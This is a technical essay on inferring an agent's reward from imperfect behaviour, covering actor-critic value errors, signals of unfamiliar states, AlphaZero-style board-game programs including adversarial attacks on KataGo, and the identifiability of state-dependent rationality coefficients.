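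One likely reason for the difference is that SAC, like TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced this rule in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* after finding that an ordinary actor-critic algorithm overestimated its returns. They noted that the expected minimum falls as the estimates become noisier, so the rule favours states whose values the critics estimate reliably. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) writes the rule as the mean of the two estimates minus their standard deviation, so it penalises disagreement. The Amidar agent's double-Q correction has no such penalty. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) reports that critics trained with the minimum rule underestimated actual returns on several control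 tasks, and that in Ant the error kept growing.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates probably cannot by itself produce a shortfall of 235 points in a single step. If the critics' errors were independent and normally distributed, they would need a standard deviation of about 420. But the shortfall can accumulate, because each state's target includes the estimate for the next state. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reduction of 2.4 points per step adds up to 240. The reductions would have to occur mainly around unfamiliar postures, since the critic's values in the agents' own states are not low.

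The two agents also pick actions differently, which may also matter. The Amidar agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it favours overestimated actions even in states it has never encountered. SAC's actor learned to maximise the critic's estimate only in states from the replay buffer, so in an unfamiliar posture it may not choose the action that the critic overrates most.

The training data may have contributed too. A robot learning to walk falls often, and the simulator ends the run each time, so the critic learns low values for awkward postures. An altered Amidar board, by contrast, may get roughly the value of the ordinary board it resembles. In *FAR* (2026), which studies robots that retry failed tasks, a standard critic trained on demonstrations tends to overestimate the value of failure states that the robot meets later. Repeating the handover with single-critic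 SAC agents would show how much the minimum rule contributes.

### Signals that an observer could read

An observer with access to the agent's networks could use signs of low competence to weight the evidence. In the Bayesian calculation, each action's log-likelihood would count with a weight between zero and one,

log P(R | data) = log P(R) + Σ_i w(s_i) log π(a_i|s_i; R) + constant.

If the weight w is zero just after a handover, a fall at that point no longer counts as evidence about the reward. Setting the weights requires a signal that is low where the agent is unskilled and high elsewhere.

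The critic's value is the easiest signal to read, but it estimates how much reward will follow, which depends on both the agent's skill and how good the state is. An agent may play perfectly from a state where little reward is available. The handover experiment partly avoids this problem because other agents had done well from all the states. Even so, no single threshold separates success from failure. The critic's value averaged 140 in the hardened PPO agents' states where SAC agents succeeded, but 145 in the TD3 agents' states where SAC agents failed. In Hopper, after a handover from another SAC agent, the value averaged 337 for failures and 355 for successes, and values within each group varied by more than that difference.

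Some recent systems monitor how the value changes over time. *FAR* treats a marked drop as a sign of failure, and *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a separate value model to track progress through a task and alert an operator. But an observer who can read a critic can learn the reward more directly. If we ignore SAC's bonus for randomness, an accurate critic satisfies r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)], so the observer could calculate the reward from successive values without modelling the agent's skill. The calculation is least reliable where the critic is inaccurate, including in unfamiliar states.

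Ensemble disagreement is the variation among the outputs of several networks trained on the same problem from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but their outputs depend more on the starting weights where data are thin. Plain variance also includes randomness in the environment, as *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates this randomness from the effect of thin data by having each network predict a whole distribution of returns and measuring how much the distributions differ.

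The networks can also agree on a wrong answer. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) argues that an ensemble of critics can detect a change in the environment's dynamics because the change alters the true values. But critics trained only under the old dynamics might all still predict the old values.

Random network distillation (RND) needs only two networks. One has fixed random weights. The other, the predictor, trains to reproduce the first one's outputs on the training states, and its error on a new state measures how unfamiliar that state is. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks the squared error has the same distribution, up to a constant factor, as the variance of an ensemble trained on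 the same inputs. In the paper's formulas, this variance depends on the training inputs but not on the values the networks learn to predict. In that limit, both signals therefore measure how well the training data cover a state and carry no information about which mistakes are harmful. Real networks have finite width, and an ensemble of critics learns from its own changing estimates, so the two signals can differ in practice.

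Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested how well unfamiliarity predicts failure in robots that had learned five tasks by imitation, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The score averages the share of failed runs that a method flagged and the share of successful runs that it did not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. RND, the measure of unfamiliarity, averaged 0.67, ranging from 0.55 to 0.80 across the tasks. A measure of how scattered the policy's possible actions were averaged 0.74. Raising an alarm only when both measures were high scored 0.78, catching 91% of failures but flagging 35% of successful runs. The robots could often cope with unfamiliar situations, so unfamiliarity alone caused false alarms. The scatter measure would not detect a network that confidently repeats the same mistake.

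Pseudo-counts estimate the visit count n(s) when exact states rarely recur. One method uses a model of how probable each state is. Suppose the model gives s probability ρ, and probability ρ′ after training on one more occurrence of s. If these were ordinary frequencies among N visits, they would equal n/N and (n+1)/(N+1). Solving for n gives

n = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Another method divides the states into cells and counts the visits to each. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a uniform grid can put neighbouring states into different cells, which makes the counts inaccurate. Its method instead learns a code for each group of similar states and counts how often each code occurs.

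Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, point out that the error in RND has no clear interpretation as a number of visits, and they change the method so that it does. Each time the agent visits a state, the predictor's target is a fresh random draw with a known mean and variance σ². After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared error relative to the mean is σ²/n. Dividing the squared error by σ² therefore gives an estimate of 1/n, though training errors in a real predictor distort it. Fang and colleagues used the estimate to encourage agents to explore, which does not show whether it predicts failure.

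Even an exact count of visits would be an imperfect measure of competence. A humanoid agent may visit a posture thousands of times early in training, fall each time, and never learn to recover from it. Conversely, the agents that practised from old states recovered from postures that their own past states did not cover.

All four signals may also drift during a run. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 methods for detecting unusual conditions in six environments, including Ant and Humanoid. Eight appeared to detect a change partway through runs in which nothing had changed, because their scores drifted. Mittag and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the score from a normal run at the same time step. Without such a correction, an observer might give less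 weight to the later part of every run. The best detectors recognised faults such as corrupted observations very well, but a handover between agents involves no fault. Mittag and colleagues note that methods that check whether each movement has its predicted effect can miss an agent that has merely entered unfamiliar territory.

Giving less weight to behaviour in unfamiliar states can also discard useful evidence. SAC agents kept the humanoid running from 62% of other SAC agents' states, and a signal based on coverage would reduce the weight of those successes along with the falls. The successes show that the agent works to stay upright even from a posture it does not normally use. On its usual path, a reward for running and a reward for holding one particular posture would predict much the same behaviour, so an observer who ignored the unfamiliar states would have little evidence to distinguish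 the two rewards.

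## Board-game programs: rare positions and hard positions

An agent can make a mistake in a state because it rarely reached that state in training, or because finding the best action takes a lot of planning. The experiments on Atari games and walking robots point to the first cause, but they had no independent measure of how difficult each state was. Some board games, such as Connect Four, provide one. A computer can solve Connect Four exactly, and the time it takes on a position shows how much search the position requires. Researchers can also count how often each position came up in training. Rare positions in Connect Four tend to be easy to solve and common ones hard, so the two causes would lead to mistakes in different positions.

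### Errors from limited planning

Some models of imperfect agents assume that the agent plans step by step and stops too early. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, call the amount of planning the agent's inference budget. The observer cannot see this budget and infers it together with the agent's goal. In outline, let π_k(a|s;R) be the probability that the agent takes action a after k steps of planning for reward R. The observer then averages over the possible budgets:

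P(a|s,R) = Σ_k P(k) π_k(a|s;R).

The Boltzmann-rational model starts from the optimal values and adds the same amount of noise everywhere. A budget model runs the planning and stops it early, so it predicts more errors where a good action takes more steps to find.

The two models differ most on large mistakes. Suppose a chess player who looks two moves ahead takes a pawn and loses her queen on the third move. Under the true reward, the Boltzmann-rational model gives this terrible move a very low probability. A model with a budget of two moves predicts that she will take the pawn, and that she will do so again whenever the position recurs. Unlike a low β, a planning budget can therefore account for repeated errors, as long as they occur where the agent needed to search further than it did.

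Jacob and colleagues tested their model on three tasks: inferring people's destinations from their routes, speakers' meanings from their words, and the next move in human chess games. The model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models. The inferred budgets correlated with measures of the players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

There is separate evidence that difficulty matters in human chess. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied positions with only a few pieces left, where precomputed tables called tablebases give the result of perfect play. They counted a move as an error if it worsened that result for the player making it. Amateurs make many errors in such positions, and even the world's best players make some. Chess textbooks devote much of their space to these endings, so top players' errors are unlikely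 to come from lack of study.

Unlike a human player, a trained program may search thousands of positions before each move, but it relies on a neural network to judge them, and that network was trained on some positions far more often than others.

### Common positions are the hard ones

The AlphaZero algorithm learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimates the result of the game, v, and gives each move a probability. A tree search then explores continuations, spending most of its time on moves that the network rates highly. The program usually plays the move that the search tried most often. Training pushes v towards the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search.

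Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters, and in Oware they sow and capture seeds. Every agent searched 300 steps per move. The frequencies of positions in training followed a power law. The nth most common position appeared roughly 1/n^α times as often as the most common one, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. At α = 1, the thousandth most common position appears one-thousandth as often as the most common one.

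Branching alone can produce this pattern. Suppose players choose at random among seven moves at every turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After d moves there are 7^d possible positions, each occurring in one game out of 7^d. If positions are ranked from most to least frequent, about 7^d/6 positions with fewer moves come before these. A position's frequency multiplied by its rank n is therefore between 1/6 and 7/6, so frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n. Neumann and Gros also found a power law when players chose at random in the real Connect Four and Pentago. Very uneven coverage thus follows largely from the rules of the game, even when the agent has no preferences or skill.

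For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros measured the network's value loss, (z − v)², where z is the true value from an exact solver and v is the network's estimate. When positions were ranked from most to least common, the loss rose steadily along the ranking, and larger networks had lower losses. The time the solver needed fell exponentially along the same ranking, because the most common positions are openings with most of the game still to play. The network's estimates were therefore best where search is hardest, so the difficulty of search alone does not explain the errors.

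The labels may account for part of this result. The first player wins Connect Four with perfect play, so the most common positions in a strong agent's games may nearly all have the same value. A network could learn to output that value without learning much about each position. The comparison also tests only the network's estimates, without the tree search that follows.

### Larger networks that get worse at openings

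Coverage follows a different pattern in Oware and Checkers because captures empty the board, and games that began differently end in the same few positions. Two kings, for example, can stand on a Checkers board in only 992 ways. The hundred most common Oware positions are all openings, but late positions make up more than 80% of those ranked soon after. At that point in the ranking, value loss jumped by up to a factor of ten for all but the largest networks, although late positions are much easier to solve by search.

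The largest networks avoided this jump but were weaker players. In both games, playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then declined. Large Oware networks predicted results better than small ones from late positions but worse from openings. The largest network's estimates for openings improved early in training and then deteriorated. This Oware evidence is weaker than the Connect Four comparison with a solver, because the prediction losses compare the estimates with the results of the agents' own games, which change as the agents improve.

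Neumann and Gros propose that the network forgets openings because their results change during training. As the agents improve, an opening that used to win may start to lose, so the network has to keep revising its estimate. Late positions are more stable, since a nearly finished game has almost the same result whoever plays it. Earlier research had found that changing targets can leave parts of a network inactive, and a large network that has already fitted the late positions might then lose what it knew about openings. This remains a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the analysis leaves out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the training data.

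Visit counts would be a misleading measure of these agents' skill, because the openings have the highest counts and the largest networks get worse at them. An observer who assumed that a medium-sized Oware agent and a large one were equally skilled would infer different rewards for them, as with the Amidar agents that had practised different states. Planning budgets would not show the difference in skill either, since both agents search 300 steps per move.

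### From value errors to wrong moves

Value loss is a poor measure of how well a network chooses moves, because a network with a low loss can still rank them wrongly. Suppose one move wins and another draws, so their true values are 1 and 0. A network that estimates them at −0.2 and −1 ranks them correctly, with an average squared error of 1.22. A network that estimates them at 0.49 and 0.51 ranks them in the wrong order, but its average squared error is 0.26.

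Search further weakens the link between rare positions and bad moves. Neumann and Gros note that near the end of a game, where few continuations remain, even a search not guided by a network could find the best move. A Connect Four program may therefore play well in rare late positions even if its network estimates them poorly. If so, giving less weight to rare positions would discard useful evidence, as it would with the robots' successful handovers.

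Neumann and Gros did use the Connect Four solver to check moves as well as values. They calculated the probability that an agent's search would select an optimal move, meaning one that keeps a win or, where no win is possible, a draw. The program draws its final move from

π(a|s) ∝ N(s,a)^(1/T),

where N(s,a) is the number of times the search tried the move and T is a temperature that sets how random the choice is. The probability of an optimal move stayed constant up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then fell. They reported this result by temperature, not by rarity, so it does not show whether the agents made more mistakes in rare positions.

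The formula for the final move has the Boltzmann form, since N^(1/T) = exp((1/T) ln N). The logarithm of the search count N replaces the action value, and β equals 1/T. At T = 0.5, the program is nine times as likely to play a move that the search tried three times as often. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise is therefore right about this last step, but the counts themselves contain repeated errors because the search relies on the network's estimates.

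*Impartial Games* (2022) tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program of the AlphaZero type, on a position that works like Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. With heaps of three and two, the winning move is to take one counter from the larger heap, because the player can then copy whatever the opponent does. In the equivalent chess position, Leela's network gave a wrong move the highest probability, 50.4%, even though its value estimates favoured the winning move. The tree search found the winning move after examining a few positions. A budget model handles this case well because it predicts the error without search and the correct move with a little search.

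There is also evidence that rarity affects the choice of moves. Neumann and Gros report that Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained some networks on positions sampled in proportion to how often they occurred in annotated human chess games, and others on the same games with all positions sampled equally often, which gave rare ones more weight. The networks trained with equal sampling solved chess puzzles more accurately. Puzzles test the choice of move, so this result suggests that better coverage of rare positions improves choices as well as estimates, at least on puzzles.

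A fuller test would compare a program's moves with those of an exact solver and sort the errors by both rarity and difficulty. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) sets up part of this test for Go endgames, using an exact solver to study how search changes the choice of move. No exact solver exists for full-sized Go, but researchers have found positions where a program far stronger than any human makes mistakes an amateur would avoid.

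### KataGo's circular groups

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned the game by AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not read its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

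The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

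More search helped against the adversary, but KataGo still lost most games. Search is measured in visits, the positions the program examines per move. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is already enough to play far better than the best humans. It won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

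The way the search chooses what to examine suggests why it helps so slowly. In AlphaZero, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c p(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions already examined after the move, p is the probability that the network gives the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the search has seldom tried. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, a move that saves the ring and a move elsewhere both appear to win, so Q barely favours the first. The search can find the error by reaching the capture itself, but it rarely visits lines to which the network gives low probability, so it repeats the network's mistake many times before correcting it.

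These positions are hard for a search that depends on this particular network, but a human learner can understand the threat from a few examples. A budget model that plans with accurate values would therefore misclassify them.

### More training positions and different networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where an opponent was already using the trick. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games in one test against a version from May 2023. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* describes large changes in KataGo's estimates within two months. By then, a few tenths of a percent of practice games began from such positions, and the commenter infers that the positions must have been much rarer before. This is good evidence that their rarity in training was one cause of the weakness. Earlier training,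 equivalent to more than 15,000 days on one powerful graphics processor, had not removed the weakness, but a small change in the starting positions removed it for this opponent.

The repair did not last. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions and tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained opponents won.

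| Program under attack | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| 2022 KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences can't be ranked by these rates, because the opponents had different amounts of training. The 17.5% figure comes from 40 games. Still, every version lost often, even when it used far more search than KataGo needs to beat the best humans.

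In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the current opponent. It usually learned to beat that opponent more than 95% of the time, and it could still beat earlier ones. A new opponent then won by changing the size of the ring, its location or the stones inside it. Humans handle these variations about equally easily. One opponent that had never trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder when KataGo searched more.

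KataGo's developer explains the pattern in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work. Rings vary in size, in the shapes inside them and in which groups are racing to capture one another, and a short list of examples cannot cover all the combinations. KataGo learns to handle many such fights in ordinary positions because practice games contain plenty of them, but too little of this skill transfers to rings. A visit count that put all rings together would therefore overestimate KataGo's competence after the repair. A count that treated every board separately would be close to zero almost everywhere, including in ordinary positions that KataGo plays extremely well. A useful count would group positions as the network does, but an observer cannot learn that grouping from the rules of Go.

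Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. Their "gift" adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo expects to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo receives information about which moves the rule forbids, and the mistake is only two or three moves deep. KataGo's developer comments that similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games without the rule making any difference, and that the network's estimates in these positions stay the same when the rule is changed. He suspects that the network has learned from the common, harmless cases to ignore the rule. A measure of coverage based on the shape of the stones would rate the position as familiar. This error takes less search to correct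 than errors about rings.

Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. It was trained entirely through self-play and reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a version trained further won 78% at 65,536. They conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, although a much deeper transformer or a different design might avoid it. They consider self-play a likely cause, because it may leave whole kinds of position unexplored.

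Yet the type of network can matter a lot even when the training data stay the same. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both then played the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The adversary won 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning each point on those boards.

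This result is consistent with the finding that transformers remain vulnerable, because nobody trained the adversary further against the mixed network. The original adversary seldom beat the vision transformer either. The experiment does show that two networks trained on identical data can differ greatly in competence in the same positions, so no function of the visit count n(s) alone could describe both networks' competence.

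Ju and colleagues found a similar difference for ladders, long zigzag chases in which one player tries to escape capture. They extracted more than 1.6 million ladders from the human games, so ladders are not rare. They froze each network and trained a small added output to predict whether the fleeing stones escape. It was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Ladders require following a sequence across the whole board, so the errors seem to depend more on difficulty and architecture than on coverage. KataGo's May release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training larger transformers, so its developers may soon be able to test them.

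### Errors that a planning budget misreads

A budget model works well when the agent errs because it stops searching before the consequences appear, as Leela does when it chooses the wrong move in the Nim position. KataGo's failure to save a ring must have a different cause, because the amount of search that explains its ordinary play should be more than enough to save the ring.

Suppose an observer fits a budget model with accurate values to a Go program. On each of 100 ordinary moves, a deep planner would have chosen the program's move with probability 0.9 and a shallow one with probability 0.5. Together, these moves multiply the odds in favour of the deep planner by (0.9/0.5)^100, or more than 10^25. The program then fails five times to save a threatened ring. A deep planner that wants to win would fail each time with probability 0.001, and one that does not care about rings would fail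 with probability 0.5. The five failures multiply the odds in favour of indifference to rings by 500^5, or about 30 trillion.

A lower budget would explain the failures but make the 100 good moves very unlikely. The observer could instead let the budget vary from move to move. If the program plans shallowly on 5% of moves, whatever the position, and a shallow planner misses the threat half the time, then each failure has probability 0.026 under the true reward. Five failures still favour the false reward by more than two million to one. Random lapses should also occur all over the board, but the failures occur only around rings.

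Giving away two stones is even easier to misread. The observer knows that the program can look dozens of moves ahead but sees it lose the stones within two or three moves. A shallow search with accurate values would reveal the loss, so an observer using the budget model would conclude that the program wanted to give the stones away. With large Oware networks, the observer could similarly mistake forgotten openings for a change in preferences.

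The observer could correct these conclusions by running the search with the program's own value estimates v, which gives choice probabilities π_k(a|s; v). This model would predict that KataGo loses its rings at 4,096 visits and keeps more of them at ten million. But v comes from training on the true reward. To compare that reward with another candidate R, the observer needs the estimates v_R that the same training would have produced under R, including errors in rarely visited positions. For a program like KataGo, that could mean repeating the training run for every candidate.

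## A rationality coefficient for each state, and what it leaves undetermined

Predicting a network's errors may require repeating its training for every candidate reward. It takes less computation to keep the Boltzmann-rational model and give each state its own coefficient, β(s), which is high where the agent is skilled and low where it is not. The observer would then treat odd choices in unfamiliar states as weak evidence about the reward. But choices in a state depend only on β(s) multiplied by the differences in value between actions. When an agent chooses erratically, the observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent lacks skill in that state or the actions there differ little in value.

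### Skill and stakes in one number

Dividing the Boltzmann probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives their log-odds,

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β(s) [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)].

The observer can estimate the left side by counting choices. Suppose the cyclist takes one of two roads on 88% of evenings, which makes the log-odds 2. A β of 2 with a gap of 1 point between the roads fits this as well as a β of 0.5 with a gap of 4 points. Both predict 88% on later evenings too, so watching her for longer cannot separate them. Here only the product of β(s) and the gap is identifiable, meaning that enough behaviour would determine it.

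If β(s) is positive, the observer still learns which action is better, because the log-odds and the gap have the same sign. With three or more actions, the observer also learns the ratios between gaps. Suppose the cyclist takes three roads on 84%, 11% and 4% of evenings. The log-odds are about 2 between the first and second roads and about 1 between the second and third, so the first gap is about twice the second, whatever the value of β(s). The table shows what the observer can learn from unlimited behaviour under different assumptions about β.

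| What the observer knows about β | What the choices in each state determine |
|---|---|
| One known value for all states | Every gap, in points |
| One unknown positive value for all states | Every gap, up to one common factor |
| Positive in every state, otherwise unknown | The order of the actions, and the ratios between gaps in the same state |
| Unknown, and possibly negative | Only the ratios between gaps in the same state |

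The observer loses any comparison between states. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, the observer can pick any positive β(s) and any value V(s) for each state and still construct a reward that fits perfectly:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + [log π(a|s) − max_b log π(b|s)] / β(s),

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

The bracket is zero for the agent's most likely action and negative for less likely ones, so V(s) is the highest value in the state. The second line is the equation for Q* from the first section, solved for the reward. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer values first and then use this equation to get the rewards, because calculating values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem.

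With n states and m actions, the reward consists of nm numbers. The construction leaves the observer 2n free choices, V(s) and β(s) for each state. The choice of V(s) is free even when β is known and does not affect how the reward ranks policies, but the choice of β(s) does affect the ranking. With two actions per state, the reward has only 2n numbers, so behaviour determines only which action is better in each state.

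Watching an imperfect agent can reveal more about the reward than watching a perfect one, but an unknown β(s) can cancel that advantage. Chan and colleagues proved the advantage with a single state in which one action is worth a positive whole number θ and the other is worth nothing. The odds of the first action are e^(βθ), so an observer who knows β can work out θ. Without β, the observer learns only that the first action is better, which a perfect agent would also reveal.

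### What can tie the states together

The construction above needs a separate reward for every state and action. Real candidates are usually simpler, and then the same few numbers determine the gaps in many states. Suppose the cyclist loses c points per minute and q points for a fully noisy ride. From one junction she can take the main road (10 minutes, full noise), a back street (11 minutes, half the noise) or the canal path (14 minutes, no noise). The back street beats the main road by q/2 − c and the canal path by 3c − q/2. If the log-odds of the first comparison are three times those of the second, then

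q/2 − c = 3(3c − q/2), so q = 5c.

The noise bothers her as much as five extra minutes would, and the observer can work this out without knowing how familiar she is with the junction.

A count shows when this can work. With k reward weights, n states and m actions, the observer measures n(m − 1) independent log-odds. The unknowns are the k weights and n coefficients, minus one because multiplying all the weights and dividing all the coefficients by the same number changes nothing. The measurements can determine the weights up to scale only if

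n(m − 2) ≥ k − 1.

With two actions, the left side is zero, so each new junction adds one measurement and one unknown. The observer can still bound q. If the cyclist prefers the main road when it saves 12 minutes but the canal path when the main road saves only 4, then q lies between 4c and 12c.

Known dynamics can also show that two states have equal stakes. Suppose the wrong turn at either of two junctions leads onto the same detour, and the correct turn at either leads onto the same direct road. The gap in value between the two turns is then the same at both junctions. If the log-odds of the correct turn are 2 at the first junction and 0.5 at the second, the cyclist's coefficient must be four times as high at the first.

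Economists and marketing researchers face this problem when they compare surveys. Larger random shocks mean a lower β, so the estimated preferences in a noisier survey look weaker. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere drew attention to this problem in comparing choice models fitted to different data sets. If only the noise differs between two surveys, all the estimated weights in one should be the same multiple of those in the other. An observer could apply the same check to two networks. A difference in noise can explain log-odds that differ by one common factor, but if the factor changes from choice to choice, a single coefficient per network is not enough.

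Changing the environment also changes the gaps, and the observer can calculate how. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Cao and colleagues (2021) reduced the ambiguity of the reward by combining several environments, for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. If β(s) is unknown, this would also require the agent's skill in each state to stay the same when the environment changes. That is doubtful for a trained network, since filling in one segment of the Amidar board made a good agent stand still.

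### Several people with one goal

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting the coefficient vary by state and inferring it together with the reward. The proposal starts from the path model, written with costs instead of rewards, and multiplies the cost c(s) of each state by β(s):

P(path) = (1/Z) exp( −Σ_{s in path} β(s) c(s) ),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both functions are weighted sums of the same features φ(s), such as distance to the goal, with c(s) = θ_R·φ(s) and β(s) = θ_β·φ(s).

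For a single agent, the formula contains β(s) and c(s) only as a product, so an agent with uneven skill and cost c(s) behaves exactly like an evenly skilled agent with cost β(s)c(s). If both functions are written in terms of the same features, exchanging θ_R and θ_β leaves every probability unchanged, so the observer also cannot tell which weights describe the reward and which describe the skill. Lerner acknowledges that the extra parameters are redundant for one person and that the model cannot generalise from one person's data.

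The formula also describes low skill strangely, because multiplying a state's cost by a small β(s) makes the agent ignore most of the cost of being there rather than choose poorly there. Suppose two routes each cost 2 points, with β = 1 on one and β = 0.1 on the other. The formula gives the second route a probability of 86%, so the agent appears to seek out the places where it is least skilled. In the action-by-action model, a low β(s) makes only the choices in s more random. That model better describes a robot that stumbles in an unfamiliar posture, although it also treats the stumbling as noise.

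Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in skill, so each person i has separate skill weights but the same θ_R. Similarly, knowing that 6 and 10 are each the product of a common number and a personal one suggests that the common number is 2, which 6 alone would not. If the features vary enough, observing two people with different patterns of skill can determine the shared cost function up to scale.

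The remedy depends on the restriction to a few features. If each person can have any β_i(s) in each state, the observer can double everyone's coefficient in one state, halve the cost there, and predict the same paths. Comparing people then reveals only who is better than whom in each state. Networks trained with the same algorithm on the same task would be a difficult case, because they probably practised and neglected many of the same states. An observer could mistake their shared lack of skill in a state for a low cost there.

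The evidence that Lerner's model works is one small test, whose result Lerner describes as preliminary. Lerner generated paths on a grid from the model itself, with θ_R = (0, 1) and θ_β = (1, 100), and reports recovering both pairs from a discrete set of possible values. Exchanging the two pairs would not change the probability of any path. The single pair of skill weights suggests that the test used a single agent. If so, only the choice of candidate values or the prior can have ruled out the exchanged version.

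Lerner planned further experiments, but did not run them, on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in eight tasks. In the one most useful for reward inference, Lerner would have trained one policy on the reward inferred with a β for each state and another on the reward inferred with a single β, then scored both on the game's real objective. Lerner notes that this comparison would be unfair unless the single-β model had a separate β for each person, because the per-state model takes the player's identity as an input. The method also assumes that people do not improve while being observed.

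### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

An observer who assumes one β for every state may still learn something true about the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies an observer who assumes one rule for turning rewards into policies while the agent follows another. Given unlimited behaviour, the observer settles on a reward that would produce the agent's policy under the assumed rule. The paper determines exactly when this reward is certain to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and when it is certain to rank all policies in the same order. The results hold for finite problems in which every state is reachable.

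For a Boltzmann observer, the inferred reward is certain to have the right optimal policies if and only if the agent's rule meets two conditions, whatever the true reward is:

- The agent takes every action with some probability above zero.
- In every state, its most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones.

The observer therefore correctly infers the best action in every state, however much skill varies, provided that β(s) is always positive and the policy is otherwise Boltzmann.

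The ranking of all policies is a stricter test. The inferred ranking is certain to be right only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a single coefficient for all states. That coefficient may differ from the one the observer assumes, and may even depend on the reward. A wrong single β only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking. In *Partial Identifiability*, Skalse and Abate explain informally that a model able to produce every policy has one spare dimension in which rewards can change without changing the ranking. A single unknown β accounts for that dimension, but a separate β(s) for each state adds many more.

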